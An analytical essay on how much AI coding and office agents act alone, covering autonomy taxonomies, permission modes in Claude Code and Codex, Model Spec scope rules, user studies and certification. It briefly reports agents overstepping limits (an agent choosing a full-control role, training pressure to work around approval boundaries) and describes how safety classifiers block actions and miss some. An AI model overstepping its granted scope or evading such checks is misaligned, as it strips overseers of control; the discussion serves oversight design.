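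They recommend that designers balance a machine's autonomy with its capability, using capability as a guide to how much freedom it should have. But they measure capability relative to a situation. A thermostat runs a heating system well without supervision but would fail as an outdoor sensor in Antarctica. This supports the more generous reading of Zheng and colleagues' rule, since a simple system can be enough for a simple job.

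Bradshaw and colleagues go further and reject ordered levels of autonomy. They cite the Defense Science Board, which advises the US Department of Defense and had urged it to stop debating how to define the levels. The board pointed out that many functions run at once during a mission, and that people and machines may share each of them differently. Bradshaw and colleagues add that it isn't always clear which of two actions is more autonomous. The board's objection applies to ExxonMobil's data agent, which might search for gaps without help while a person approves each repair. Calling the whole system A3 hides that difference. The level is still useful to a reviewer who has to approve or reject a system and can't write a separate rule for every function.

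In *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Shneiderman objects to the assumption that more automation must mean less human control. He blames Sheridan and Verplank's ten levels and the SAE's driving levels for spreading it, and replaces their single scale with separate axes for automation and human control. A digital camera can be high on both, because it sets much of the exposure and focus while the photographer decides what to shoot. He thinks designers should usually aim for this combination, especially in complex tasks that people don't yet understand well.

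Shneiderman's argument refutes Feng and colleagues less directly than it might seem, because he largely uses "automation" to mean how much of the work a machine does, while they define autonomy by how little the user is involved. A camera that takes a picture only when someone presses the button is highly automated but has little autonomy. He is more clearly right that a single scale groups together controls that can be set separately. For example, an agent that works without asking but lets its user correct it at any time fits none of Feng and colleagues' levels.

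Shneiderman also accepts some machines with high automation and low human control. Airbags and pacemakers have to act before anyone could intervene, so their designers must test them extremely carefully. *Human-controllable AI* (2025), a paper that relabels his automation axis "AI autonomy", treats this combination as a problem to avoid, citing trading algorithms that could destabilise a market before traders can react. Shneiderman's position is better, since the combination is acceptable when the task is predictable enough. His example of excessive automation is the software that contributed to the Boeing 737 MAX crashes. Its designers thought it could not fail, so they left it out of the manual and didn't train pilots to override it.

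### Ceiling, cause or no constraint

The calculator agent shows how far the schemes differ once a system is weak and its job is narrow.

| Scheme | What capability does | Where the calculator agent belongs |
|---|---|---|
| Feng and colleagues | Influences autonomy, but the developer chooses the level | High autonomy |
| Morris and colleagues | Makes higher levels workable | Unclear, since they list only general AI as unlocking the top level |
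| Mitchell and colleagues | Affects how often the agent errs, not its level | Below full autonomy, since it can't write and run its own code |
| Zheng and colleagues | Sets the highest level allowed | Probably A1 or A2, with a person starting or carrying out the work |

Morris and colleagues come closest to treating capability as a cause of autonomy. They expect the two to be correlated, because better systems make new ways of working practical and people then adopt some of them. Records of how people use agents could support or undermine this claim. Feng and colleagues oppose a stronger view, that autonomy is an inevitable result of capability.

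Zheng and colleagues' ceiling is a rule for reviewers, not a physical limit. Someone could connect a C2 forecasting model to a company's ordering system and have ordinary software buy stock every night based on the forecasts. The company might regret this if demand were volatile and the orders were large. If the system only reordered printer paper, requiring a person to place every order would probably waste more money than it saved.

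## What settings and training determine how much an agent does alone?

A level of autonomy on a reviewer's form has no effect until somebody builds it into an agent. For the agent fixing the payment bug, people can do this by choosing its tools, deciding which commands need approval and who or what approves them, and writing instructions for the model. But the model also has a tendency to ask or to carry on, which its developer shaped in training and the programmer can't turn off in the settings.

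### Changing what an agent can do or when it stops

Safin and Balta describe three tactics for adjusting an agent's autonomy and three for adjusting its agency, meaning what it can access and change.

| Tactic | What it could mean for the payment bug | What it moves |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoint | The fix always waits for the programmer before it goes live | Autonomy, down |
| Escalation | The agent stops to ask because two payment records contradict each other | Autonomy, down at that step |
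| Delegation | A second agent writes the tests instead of a colleague | Autonomy, up |
| Tool provisioning | The agent gains or loses a tool that reads customer records | Agency, up or down |
| Tool fencing | The database tool rejects any change to the refunds table | Agency, down |
| Write staging | Refunds go into a pending list before any money moves | Agency, down |

Tool fencing works whatever the model does, because the tool itself rejects forbidden requests. Escalation usually depends on the agent recognising when a task is beyond its ability, so an agent that judges its limits badly will stop too often or too rarely. Safin and Balta count write staging as an agency tactic because it makes an action reversible, regardless of who authorises it. But if a person has to confirm each draft, staging also reduces the agent's autonomy at that step.

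In one example, a public organisation uses an agent to sort incoming documents and email each one to the right department. The designers gave the agent an email tool and blocked it from making most other changes to the records system. They could have required an expert to confirm every email, but as the sorting became more accurate, they left this step out of the working system. An expert now sees only the documents that the system is unsure about.

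The designers could raise the agent's autonomy without giving it new powers, which supports treating autonomy as a separate setting, but they raised it because the system had improved. Safin and Balta expect this to happen more widely, since a task that needs human approval with a weak model may be safe without it with a stronger one. They don't report the error rate at which the checkpoint became unnecessary, so it is hard to judge whether removing it was prudent.

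### One command in Claude Code's auto mode

Most users of coding agents choose a permission mode instead of designing these controls themselves. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) explains how one such mode works and announces that new sessions on several paid plans will start in it from August.

Suppose the agent is about to run a Python script that deletes the duplicate charges from the shop's live database. The programmer, tired of permission prompts, has written a rule that allows any Python command.

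Claude Code checks permission rules first. A narrow rule, such as one that allows the project's test command, still applies in auto mode, so that command runs without going to the classifier. Auto mode sets the Python rule aside because a Python script can do almost anything, including deleting files and sending data elsewhere. It doesn't change the programmer's settings file, and the rule applies again as soon as she switches to another mode. If auto mode kept such broad rules, it would do little for many people, since nearly half of the active users of the command-line version had written one by June 2026.

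The classifier then checks the script for actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's environment, and compares them with what the user asked for. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing data, but Claude chose a role with full control of the account, and the classifier caught the mismatch. Claude Code also gives the classifier relevant facts, such as which unsaved changes to a project a command could discard. Deleting payment records from a live database is destructive, so the classifier would probably block the script.

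After a block, Claude usually looks for a safer route, perhaps a script that only lists the duplicate charges, or asks the programmer for the go-ahead. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking her to approve actions. The session limit matters because an agent whose every other action was blocked would never reach three in a row.

Anthropic designed the classifier never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even with the programmer's go-ahead. Anthropic calls this category a hard denial. To send the code anyway, she has to leave auto mode or run the command herself. An organisation can add its own hard denials, which apply even when an employee asks for the action.

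In Safin and Balta's terms, an ordinary block lowers the agent's autonomy for that action, because the decision can return to the user. A hard denial is closer to a limit on agency, because the user cannot override it in that mode. It is still weaker than a restriction built into the tool, because it depends on a classifier that makes mistakes. In Anthropic's test, the classifier blocked 89 per cent of the dangerous commands, and the company recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

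### Separate settings in Codex

Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, has separate settings for where it can act and when it must ask for approval. According to *Agent approvals & security*, part of its 2026 documentation, the operating system enforces a sandbox that limits which files the agent can touch, typically to those in the current project. Network access is off by default.

An approval policy determines when the agent has to stop and ask for permission. OpenAI lists three common policies for Codex. Under "untrusted", Codex asks before running any command outside a trusted set. Under "on-request", it works freely inside the sandbox and asks before going beyond it. Under "never", it doesn't ask.

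The "never" setting gives an agent full access only if the user also turns the sandbox off. An agent that never asks but stays inside a sandbox has high autonomy and limited agency. In principle, the programmer could instead turn the sandbox off and choose "untrusted", which would give the agent much more agency and less autonomy. She can therefore set autonomy and agency separately in a real product, much as Feng and colleagues imagined with their two hypothetical agents.

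A third setting determines who answers the agent's requests. The user does so by default, but can delegate this to a second Codex agent. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes this change as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant". This is accurate about agency, since the sandbox stays the same size, but misleading about autonomy, because the user is less involved. OpenAI is clearer on its research blog, where it writes that Auto-review expands what Codex can do without human intervention.

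The Codex reviewer checks fewer actions than Claude Code's classifier does. Claude Code's auto mode sends each action to the classifier unless a narrow rule has already allowed it, whereas OpenAI's reviewer handles only requests that would otherwise have waited for a person. If Codex replaces working payment code with a bad fix inside the project folder, the reviewer doesn't check the change and so can't prevent the mistake. The sandbox limits the damage to that folder.

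When the reviewer refuses a request, Codex tells the main agent not to pursue the same result through a workaround. The agent must find a materially safer alternative or stop and ask. Three refusals in a row, or ten in the last fifty reviews, end the agent's current turn. The user can then let the agent retry that exact action once, though the reviewer may refuse it again.

A person's refusal can be hard to interpret. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 about the permissions they give to AI agents. They conclude that permission systems should distinguish between rejecting one action and rejecting a whole approach. For example, a programmer who refuses to let an agent run a script that deletes duplicate charges may want a backup first, or she may want the agent to stay out of the live database. With a yes-or-no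 prompt, the agent has to guess which she means, and a persistent agent may try again.

### Plans, prompts and written rules

The programmer can avoid some of these misunderstandings by approving a plan before the work starts. This settles several decisions at once and leaves the agent to carry them out. But unlike a sandbox, an approved plan limits the agent only if the agent follows it.

OpenAI tries to make its models keep to such agreements through the *Model Spec*, a public document describing how they should behave. The October 2025 version requires an agent and its user to share a clear understanding of the agent's scope, which covers the sub-goals it may pursue, the costs and side effects that are acceptable, and when it must pause.

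In one example, a user asks for a business trip to London. Before booking anything, the agent proposes a list of reservations, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline, then waits for corrections. It must then stay within the agreed scope, even if a step outside it seems to be in the user's interest, though it can ask the user for a wider scope. Every scope must include a time limit, after which the agent stops until the user confirms a new one. Any agent that takes over part of the work must respect the same scope. OpenAI warns against making the scope so narrow that users have to confirm trivial actions, because they might get into the habit of confirming everything.

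OpenAI replaced this version several times, most recently on 29 October 2026. Clubic's *OpenAI veut que ChatGPT comprenne vos intentions* reports that the new version keeps the London example and the ban on exceeding the agreed limits. In another example, a user tells ChatGPT to get a $150 airline fee cancelled by any means necessary, but the airline makes exceptions only for bereaved passengers. The user's instruction doesn't permit lying, so ChatGPT may not invent a death in the family. It has to admit that it failed and ask whether the user is willing to pay.

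In the 2025 version, the rule on controlling side effects was a "root" rule, which neither developers nor users could override. According to Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026), it is now a user-level principle. The 2025 version let developers and users explicitly override rules at that level, so if the ranking still works this way, the programmer could tell the agent to delete old test data without making a backup first. The change is probably modest in practice, as Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds the new document similar to the old one in both philosophy and practice.

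Developers who build products on a model can also influence its behaviour through a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's request. An online shop might tell its agent to finish the job before reporting back, or to ask before opening any customer record. Auto mode includes an instruction like the first, and Codex's warning against workarounds is a cautious instruction that arrives mid-task. A developer can change a system prompt in minutes without retraining the model, but the model may misread or ignore it.

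### The trained tendency to ask

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Model Spec, the company's written rules for its models, as partly a target, usually up to three months ahead of what the models do. Training may lag behind a change in the rules or accidentally teach the opposite, and it can't cover every situation that users create. A model may also behave well in training for the wrong reasons and then behave differently in an unfamiliar setting. After the October 2026 revision, CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines* reported that current models did not yet fully reflect the new text.

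Training can also make an agent less likely to ask for approval. OpenAI says it optimised the main Codex agent to complete the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle, and that this is why it gave approval reviews to a separate agent with a narrower job. The explanation is plausible because an agent that stops to ask hasn't finished, so training that rewards only finished work would favour carrying on. But it doesn't show how strong the pressure is in any particular model.

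The newest rules leave more to what a model learned in training. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that as models take more consequential actions, they need good judgement in situations that their instructions don't address. If a coding agent finds a second, unrelated fault in the checkout page and nobody has told it what to do about other faults, its training largely determines whether it asks, fixes the fault or leaves it alone. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and don't teach a model what to do in difficult cases. If he is right, the rules give the least guidance when it is hardest to decide whether to ask or proceed.

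OpenAI has published Model Spec Evals, which partly track this behaviour. They are test scenarios that measure how well successive models comply with each section of the Model Spec. OpenAI reports broad improvement over time, a small part of which comes from judging older models by newer rules. But the scores don't measure how often an agent asks. A model that settles everything with one question at the start and a model that asks five times along the way could both comply.

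A better test would be to give two models the same tasks, tools, system prompt and permission settings, then count how often each asked a question, worked around an obstacle or requested access beyond its sandbox. Question counts from everyday use are weaker evidence, because people may give a new model harder work or describe their tasks differently.

### The same settings with a new model

Suppose Anthropic puts a new model into Claude Code and the programmer changes none of her settings. When the old model found two reasonable fixes for the double charge, it asked which one she preferred, but the new model picks one and continues. When the classifier blocked a command, the old model tended to ask for her approval, while the new one looks for another way to do the task. The agent's granted autonomy is unchanged, but its exercised autonomy has risen. It could have fallen instead if the new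 model had asked more questions.

When a model reviews an agent's actions, an update to that model can also change the agent's autonomy. Anthropic strengthened auto mode's classifier after Apollo Research, an AI safety company, attacked it with synthetic examples of harmful behaviour. The updated classifier blocked some actions that the earlier one had let through, so agents in auto mode were granted slightly less autonomy even though users hadn't changed their settings.

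Feng and colleagues' main claim still holds, since a designer can keep a model fixed and change how much it does alone. But changing the model may also change the agent's autonomy, even if the settings stay the same. A developer who wants an upgraded agent to act as independently as before has to check how the new model behaves, and may have to rewrite the system prompt.

Another option is to adjust the agent's questions to each user. Salerno and colleagues describe Hedwig, a system by Shukla and colleagues that learns from developers' decisions and feedback when a coding agent should seek more input. If a new model asks too little, this could correct the problem without retraining the model. But Salerno and colleagues warn that repeated approvals may reflect fatigue instead of a real preference, so the system could also learn the wrong lesson.

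Controls outside the model carry over more reliably to a new model. A sandbox will confine the new model to the same folder, and a checkpoint will stop it every time before the fix goes live. But if the new model asks fewer questions, it will have made more of the decisions by the time the programmer sees the fix.

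## Who sets the level: the developer, the deploying organisation or the user?

Before a programmer at an online shop picks a mode for her coding agent, the agent's developer has decided which modes exist and which one is the default, and her employer may have removed some of them. She chooses among the rest, and she can often add permissions that neither the developer nor her employer had in mind.

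### The developer's default

The default determines how much autonomy an agent has for users who never change their settings. In *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), Anthropic described Claude Code's default at the time as "purposefully conservative", because it required approval for every file change and shell command. Anthropic released auto mode as a preview for Team plan customers on 24 March 2026, opened it to everyone on 10 July, and made it the default for new sessions on its individual and Team plans from 14 August.

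Anthropic kept the defaults that users had set themselves, though it asked some of them once whether they wanted to switch. Users who had never chosen a mode got auto mode. Claude Code shows them a notice the first time this happens, but they have to change the mode themselves if they don't want it. Anthropic also stopped charging these subscribers for the extra computing that the classifier uses, which removed one reason to prefer the older mode.

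In August, auto mode remained optional for enterprise customers, and for customers who reach Claude through cloud providers such as Amazon, to give their administrators time to review the change. But from version 2.1.283 of Claude Code, auto mode is the default on every plan for sessions in the terminal and in the code editor VS Code, according to Anthropic. The exception is organisations that have applied Anthropic's configuration for HIPAA, the US health privacy law. Their sessions start in Manual mode, which asks before most actions, although users can still switch to auto mode.

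On 22 October, Anthropic announced that most of its other apps would follow within a week on the Pro, Max and Team plans, and promised to email Enterprise administrators before the change reached them. In Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office work, new tasks on Enterprise plans still start in "Manually approve", except in a panel of the Chrome browser, where they already start in "Automatically approve". An employee of a large company could therefore have one default in her terminal and another in Cowork.

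These defaults depend on the customer's plan and the app, so two customers can give the same model different amounts of freedom without either choosing to. Auto mode also doesn't work with older models such as Claude Opus 4.5. Customers on those models can approve actions by hand or skip the checks altogether, but they can't use the classifier. Anthropic can also switch auto mode off from its own servers, in which case new sessions start in Manual mode whatever the customer wanted.

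### Levels and disclosure across the industry

Among the 30 agents that Staufer and colleagues surveyed, autonomy varied mainly with the type of product. Chat assistants such as Claude and Gemini mostly worked at levels 1 to 3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the user's next message. Browser agents worked at levels 4 to 5. Agents that companies had built on enterprise platforms often worked at levels 3 to 5.

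Nearly all of these agents used GPT, Claude or Gemini models, so the wide range of levels is probably due more to the companies that designed the products than to the models. It is harder to say how common low autonomy is, because Staufer and colleagues only included agents that could reach at least level 2.

Developers also differ in when their agents ask for approval. At the end of 2025, coding agents that run in a terminal asked for confirmation before sensitive operations such as editing files, while some browser agents asked only at high-risk steps such as logging in or paying. Within eight months, Anthropic had changed the default for one of the coding agents. A record of an agent's autonomy level can go out of date quickly, because the developer can change the level without releasing a new product or model.

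Companies that sell tools for building agents leave more of the decision to their customers. HubSpot, for instance, requires approval by default, but its customers can remove the requirement. Seven of the 13 enterprise products in the survey had guardrails that customers could choose to set up, but no documented sandbox. Staufer and colleagues describe the result as a joint product that neither side fully controls. HubSpot can't foresee every use, and its customers can't inspect the model.

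A customer needs evidence about how an agent behaves to choose its level carefully, but developers publish little of it. Staufer and colleagues looked for eight kinds of safety information on each of 30 agents and found nothing public in 135 of the 240 cases. For 25 of the agents, the developer had published no results from its own safety tests. Only ChatGPT Agent, Codex, Claude Code and Google's Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had a system card, a report on risks and testing, that covered the agent itself and not just the model inside it.

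Information was missing most often where autonomy was highest, in 66 per cent of cases for enterprise agents and 60 per cent for browser agents, compared with 44 per cent for chat assistants. Some developers may test their agents and keep the results private, but private results do little to help a customer decide how much to check. The researchers had little help in finding out about such tests, since companies commented substantively on only four of the 30 entries.

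### What an organisation can lock

An organisation can narrow the choices the developer offers. In Claude Code, it does this by installing managed settings on employees' computers. These settings override almost anything an employee or a project specifies. For example, the online shop could stop the agent from reading the file that holds its payment keys. It could also remove auto mode, as well as bypass mode, in which the agent skips nearly all permission checks.

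Setting a default restricts users much less than removing a mode. If an organisation makes Manual mode the default, a programmer can still switch to auto mode with a keyboard shortcut. If it disables auto mode, the shortcut no longer offers it. Garner Health, an American company, raised the starting level of autonomy by making auto mode the default for all 550 of its employees, according to Anthropic. Employees there can still switch to Manual mode if they want to approve each command.

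Employees can add to the organisation's permission lists but not remove entries, so an administrator's list of permitted commands doesn't stop them from permitting more. The programmer can't delete a rule that forbids the agent to read the payment keys, but she can add one that allows any Python command. To prevent this, the administrator has to turn on a separate setting that makes Claude Code ignore employees' rules.

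Blocking one tool may also leave another route open. Anthropic gives the example of an organisation that forbids the agent's web-fetching tool but allows shell commands, which can also download web pages. To close this route, the organisation needs to limit the agent's agency with a sandbox that restricts network access.

Anthropic has built safeguards against some mistakes into Claude Code. If an administrator mistypes the value of certain locks, Claude Code applies the strictest setting until someone corrects it. A project's shared settings file can't start a session in auto or bypass mode, so nobody can give the whole team's agents that much freedom by editing it.

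An organisation's limits on an agent hold only while it controls the computer and its employees use the approved product. A programmer with administrator rights on her own machine can edit the managed settings. She can also send her employer's code to the same model through a tool the settings don't cover. An organisation that makes its approved agent too tedious to use may therefore lose all oversight of the work, though I know of no figures on how often employees do this.

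Cowork has similar controls, with some permissive defaults and some strict ones. Anthropic lets members of an organisation use "Automatically approve" unless an owner forbids it, and members can change modes during a task. But for tools that make changes in connected services, such as a calendar or customer database, members must approve access for each task unless an owner relaxes this requirement.

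### What users do with the choice

Users who can give an agent more freedom often do. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule allowing shell commands, and nearly all of them had written a broad one. About 5 per cent of users had allowed every shell command, and another 43 per cent had allowed a whole programming language. The overall share was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

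Twenty-five per cent of interactive sessions started in bypass mode. Because this is a share of sessions, not users, a small number of heavy users could account for much of it. Some may have had good reasons, such as running the agent in an isolated environment where it could do little damage. Anthropic's finding that 62 per cent of users had ever bypassed checks or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command is harder to interpret, because bypassing checks is a drastic choice and clicking "don't ask again" is a fairly ordinary one.

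Anthropic's change of default therefore gave more autonomy to agents whose users had left Claude Code in Manual mode and approved commands one by one. It reduced the autonomy of agents whose users accepted the offer to move from bypass mode, because a classifier now reviewed their previously unreviewed actions. It also brought many users' Python commands under review for the first time, because auto mode suspends the broad rules that had allowed them.

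Salerno and colleagues surveyed practitioners about what affects their willingness to grant an agent permissions. Of the 107 who answered, 98.1 per cent were more willing to grant read-only access than other permissions. Most were also more willing to grant permissions if the agent worked in an isolated environment (82.2 per cent) or had clearly limited access (81.3 per cent). Respondents were less likely to let an agent delete files (69.2 per cent) or to grant a request that didn't fit the task (67.3 per cent).

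In the survey, 61.7 per cent of respondents said they would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1 per cent said they would never give it root access, which means full control of the computer. But people may not realise what their own settings permit. A programmer could sincerely say that she never shares sensitive data with an agent, even though months ago she approved a rule that allows any Python command. That rule would let a script read every file she can read, including customer records.

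The same practitioners oversee agents in several ways. Of those surveyed, 69.2 per cent interrupt or redirect an agent as it works, 52.3 per cent check the result at the end, 50.5 per cent set limits beforehand, and 40.2 per cent let the agent run with little active monitoring. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because people change their approach with the task.

Some reasons for changing had nothing to do with risk or the agent's skill. One interviewee said they had three hours to deliver some work, so they read nothing, tested the result once and shipped it. A deadline can raise an agent's exercised autonomy as much as a better model can. Of the respondents, 20.6 per cent said they approve requests by default, and 33.6 per cent had become less careful over time.

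The survey probably understates such habits, because people tend to describe themselves as more careful than they are. Salerno and colleagues also recruited volunteers through professional contacts and social media, and these volunteers may have stronger opinions about permissions than most developers. The results are more useful for showing which considerations matter to practitioners than for estimating how many act on them.

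Users also lack the controls they want. Of those surveyed, 56.1 per cent asked for finer control over permissions or resources. One interviewee wanted an agent to change a single project, but the available permission covered the entire workspace, and the agent changed other projects as well.

### Rules that users write in advance

In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) tested whether people control agents better when they set the rules in advance instead of answering prompts one at a time. The participants were 113 American adults who did not work in the software industry. Each supervised an AI assistant through the same simulated day of 18 actions, which covered email and calendar tasks, a trip to the airport and tidying up afterwards. The day's goals required 11 of the actions. The other seven were overreach, meaning actions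 outside the assigned task, such as buying a lounge pass or reading the user's private messages.

Yan compared three ways of handling permissions. One group approved or refused each action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and asked the participant about the rest. A third group began by setting a rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and accessing private information.

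| Yan's results | Approval of each action | Automated review | User-written rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
| Overreach actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Overreach actions approved when the participant was asked | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Average number of prompts | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions, including writing rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

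People who wrote their own rules blocked the least overreach. After adjusting for differences between actions and the order in which they appeared, Yan estimated that this group blocked 20.1 percentage points less than people who approved each action (95 per cent confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the group with automated review (3.2 to 25.8). Only the first difference remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. All three groups allowed nearly all the required actions.

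The rules had little effect mainly because participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of the 140, which left them to approve or refuse actions as they came up. Only the other 26 set the decision in advance, 16 as "never" and 10 as "allow". Of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group, 15 ran automatically under an "allow" rule, and participants approved the other 133 when the assistant asked.

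Some of this caution made sense. A "never" rule for spending would have blocked the airport ride that the task required. But every action involving private information was overreach, so a "never" rule there would not have blocked anything participants needed. Only 10 of 35 chose it, though they couldn't have known this when they wrote the rules.

It is less clear why people approved so much more after writing rules. Part of the reason may be that those who chose "never" dropped out of the later decisions and left a more permissive group, but this can't explain the whole difference. For the lounge pass, 31 of the 35 participants had chosen "ask", and 19 of them said yes. Even if the other four had all refused, 54 per cent would have approved the pass, against 32 per cent of those asked to approve each action. Perhaps writing rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk,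 but Yan's experiment can't show this.

Yan's measure of success is also debatable, because it counted an action as overreach if the task hadn't asked for it, even if the participant might have welcomed it. Calling the airport to confirm a flight counted as overreach, yet 88 per cent of the participants who had to approve each action allowed it. Some of the weaker "protection" is therefore people accepting help they hadn't requested. It is more worrying that participants sometimes approved actions they had previously ruled out. In 56 cases, an "ask" rule required someone to decide on an action they had said "never" to before the simulation, and they approved it in 24 of them.

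The experiment has other limits. The day was simulated, so no participant could lose money or privacy. Yan added people to the rule-writing group after the original random assignment, though an analysis without them gave a similar result. The automated reviewer could only allow an action or refer it to the participant, and it referred all seven overreach actions. Claude Code's classifier can block an action itself, so we can't tell from the experiment how such a classifier would compare with rules.

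Participants in all three groups had a strong sense of control, and it didn't differ reliably between groups. A company that judged its permission system by asking users whether they felt in control would have missed that the groups differed in what they blocked.

Yan also made a program that uses a language model to sort an agent's tools into categories like these, so that a rule such as "never delete" can apply across many services. In a simulated test, it failed to stop 14 per cent of the tools that a "never" rule should have blocked. In a real product, the user would write the rule, but the developer's software would partly determine what it covered.

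### Dividing control and responsibility

The case for letting developers set the level is that they can test an agent on a scale no customer can match, and most of their choices reach people who will never look at a setting. They also decide what the model learns in training, which nobody else can change. But developers profit when agents do more. Anthropic reports that auto mode users among its business customers complete about 25 per cent more code changes, though teams that adopt auto mode may have been more productive already. Such figures help sell subscriptions. A developer also can't tell whether the database its agent is using holds test data or a shop's only copy of its payment records.

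The shop does know this, and it suffers the loss if the records disappear. It can also enforce its decision on every employee, so it has the best claim to set firm limits on irreversible actions. But it can't easily judge the agent's reliability while most developers publish so little. It also can't decide every step, because a company-wide rule can't anticipate what the programmer wants from one repair.

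The programmer knows what she asked for, so she is the best judge of whether an action fits the task. Yan's results suggest that users are much worse at keeping to limits they set earlier, and Anthropic's figures show that many of them remove checks. This is a reason to ask the user only about what she wants, and to have the organisation and the developer block actions that are dangerous whatever she wants.

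The European Union's AI Act divides oversight in a similar way for systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires the provider, roughly the developer, to design such a system so that people can oversee it effectively. The provider must build in oversight measures or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system should be able to understand its limits, avoid over-relying on it, override it and stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

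These duties don't apply yet. Amendments that took effect in July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices. Even then, the duties probably wouldn't cover the agent fixing the payment bug, because repairing a shop's software isn't a listed use.

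Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority published its voluntary Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI in January 2026. The framework advises organisations to limit an agent's autonomy and access before they deploy it, and to decide when a person must approve its actions. It also gives end users some of the responsibility and expects organisations to provide the information and training they need. Article 26 of the EU AI Act puts its duties on the deploying organisation, and a person who uses an agent privately doesn't count as a deployer.

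Suppose the agent, running in auto mode, deletes genuine payments along with the duplicates. Anthropic chose the default and built the classifier that let the command through. The shop could have disabled auto mode or kept the agent away from the live database. The programmer could have switched to Manual mode. It would be unfair to put most of the blame on her if she had merely accepted the default, but fairer if she had turned on bypass mode against the shop's instructions.

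The shop's share of responsibility grows with what it knew and could have prevented. If it ignored Anthropic's advice to review high-stakes changes to live systems, it could hardly claim that the harm was unforeseeable. But the programmer would find that advice difficult to follow on her own. Auto mode is meant to spare her from seeing each command, so she would have to recognise the danger before the agent started work. The shop can decide once for everyone by denying the agent access to the live database.

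## Can an agent's autonomy level be tested separately from its capability?

An online shop can lock some of a coding agent's settings, but it mostly has to rely on the developer's account of how the agent behaves within them. Feng and colleagues propose that an independent body check this behavior and issue "autonomy certificates", each stating the highest of their five levels at which a particular agent may operate. The body would need a way to measure an agent's autonomy level separately from its capability.

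### How a developer would obtain a certificate

The developer first writes an "autonomy case", an evidence-backed argument that the agent operates at a certain level of autonomy and no higher. Feng and colleagues modelled it on the safety case, in which a developer argues that a system is safe in a particular setting. Both set out objectives, arguments that the system meets them, supporting evidence, and the conditions under which the arguments hold. For a coding agent at level 3, where the user is a consultant, one objective might be that the agent always shows the programmer its plan and revises it when she objects.

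The developer submits this case with a working copy of the agent, deployed privately for testing. Feng and colleagues suggest that the certifying body could be a government agency such as the UK AI Security Institute, a company, or a non-profit such as METR, which evaluates AI models. The body runs its own private tests and, if the agent meets the objectives, issues a certificate for the level in the case. Otherwise, the developer can revise the agent, the case or both and resubmit.

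The certificate covers the agent only with the model, prompts and tools that the body tested, and only in the environment described. If the developer changes any of these, the certificate may no longer be valid. For instance, moving an agent from a document editor to a shared whiteboard may create new tasks for the agent and its user to divide. To renew the certificate, the developer submits the updated agent and a new case. The body could speed up its review if the changes are minor.

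It may be hard to tell which changes are minor. A new model may ask fewer questions under the same settings, so changing the one line of the specifications that names the model could alter the agent's behaviour more than adding a tool would. But if the certifying body reviewed every new model in full, developers who update their agents often would spend a lot of time waiting for certificates.

Feng and colleagues expect certificates to help with risk assessment. Testers could concentrate on long-term planning in agents at levels 4 and 5, and on how agents seek feedback at levels 2 and 3. A developer could also include a level 3 autonomy case in a safety case, arguing that the agent is safe for high-stakes work because it will consult its user before acting. The strength of that argument depends on the quality of the test used to assign the level.

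### The assisted evaluation

According to Feng and colleagues, benchmarks can't test an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, because a developer can change the autonomy without changing the capability. But Lassiter and Bent report that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks.

Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation", in which a user, either a person or another AI agent, stands by to help the agent being tested. The tester chooses a pass mark, T, such as the share of tasks the agent must complete. The agent first works alone, and if it reaches T, it is at level 5. Otherwise the user starts approving and refusing its actions, as an approver would at level 4. If the agent still falls short, the user also gives advice, as at level 3, and becomes more involved each round until the agent passes. The user keeps a log throughout, and the tester determines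 the agent's level from the kind of involvement it needed to pass.

In a hypothetical use of this procedure, a tester gives two coding agents the same set of payment bugs and sets T at 80 per cent. The agents are identical except that one uses model A and the other model B. Both have an interface that shows the programmer a plan and waits for her comments before the agent changes any code. In the round without a user, the tester lets the agents proceed without comments.

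| User's involvement (invented figures) | Bugs fixed with model A | Bugs fixed with model B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55% | 82%, so level 5 |
| Approvals and refusals | 70% | Not needed |
| Approvals, refusals and advice | 84%, so level 3 | Not needed |

In the shop, both agents would still show the programmer a plan and wait for her. Her role and the interface are the same with either model, yet the test puts one agent at level 3 and the other at level 5. The test has therefore measured how much help each agent needs, which depends on its capability, rather than how much involvement the design requires.

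The tester could instead leave the pause in place during the opening round. The agent with model B would then wait for comments that never came, fix nothing, and fail to reach level 5 because of its design. Feng and colleagues don't say what to do with an agent that is built to wait, but they describe the opening round as a test of its "fully autonomous capabilities", which suggests removing the pause.

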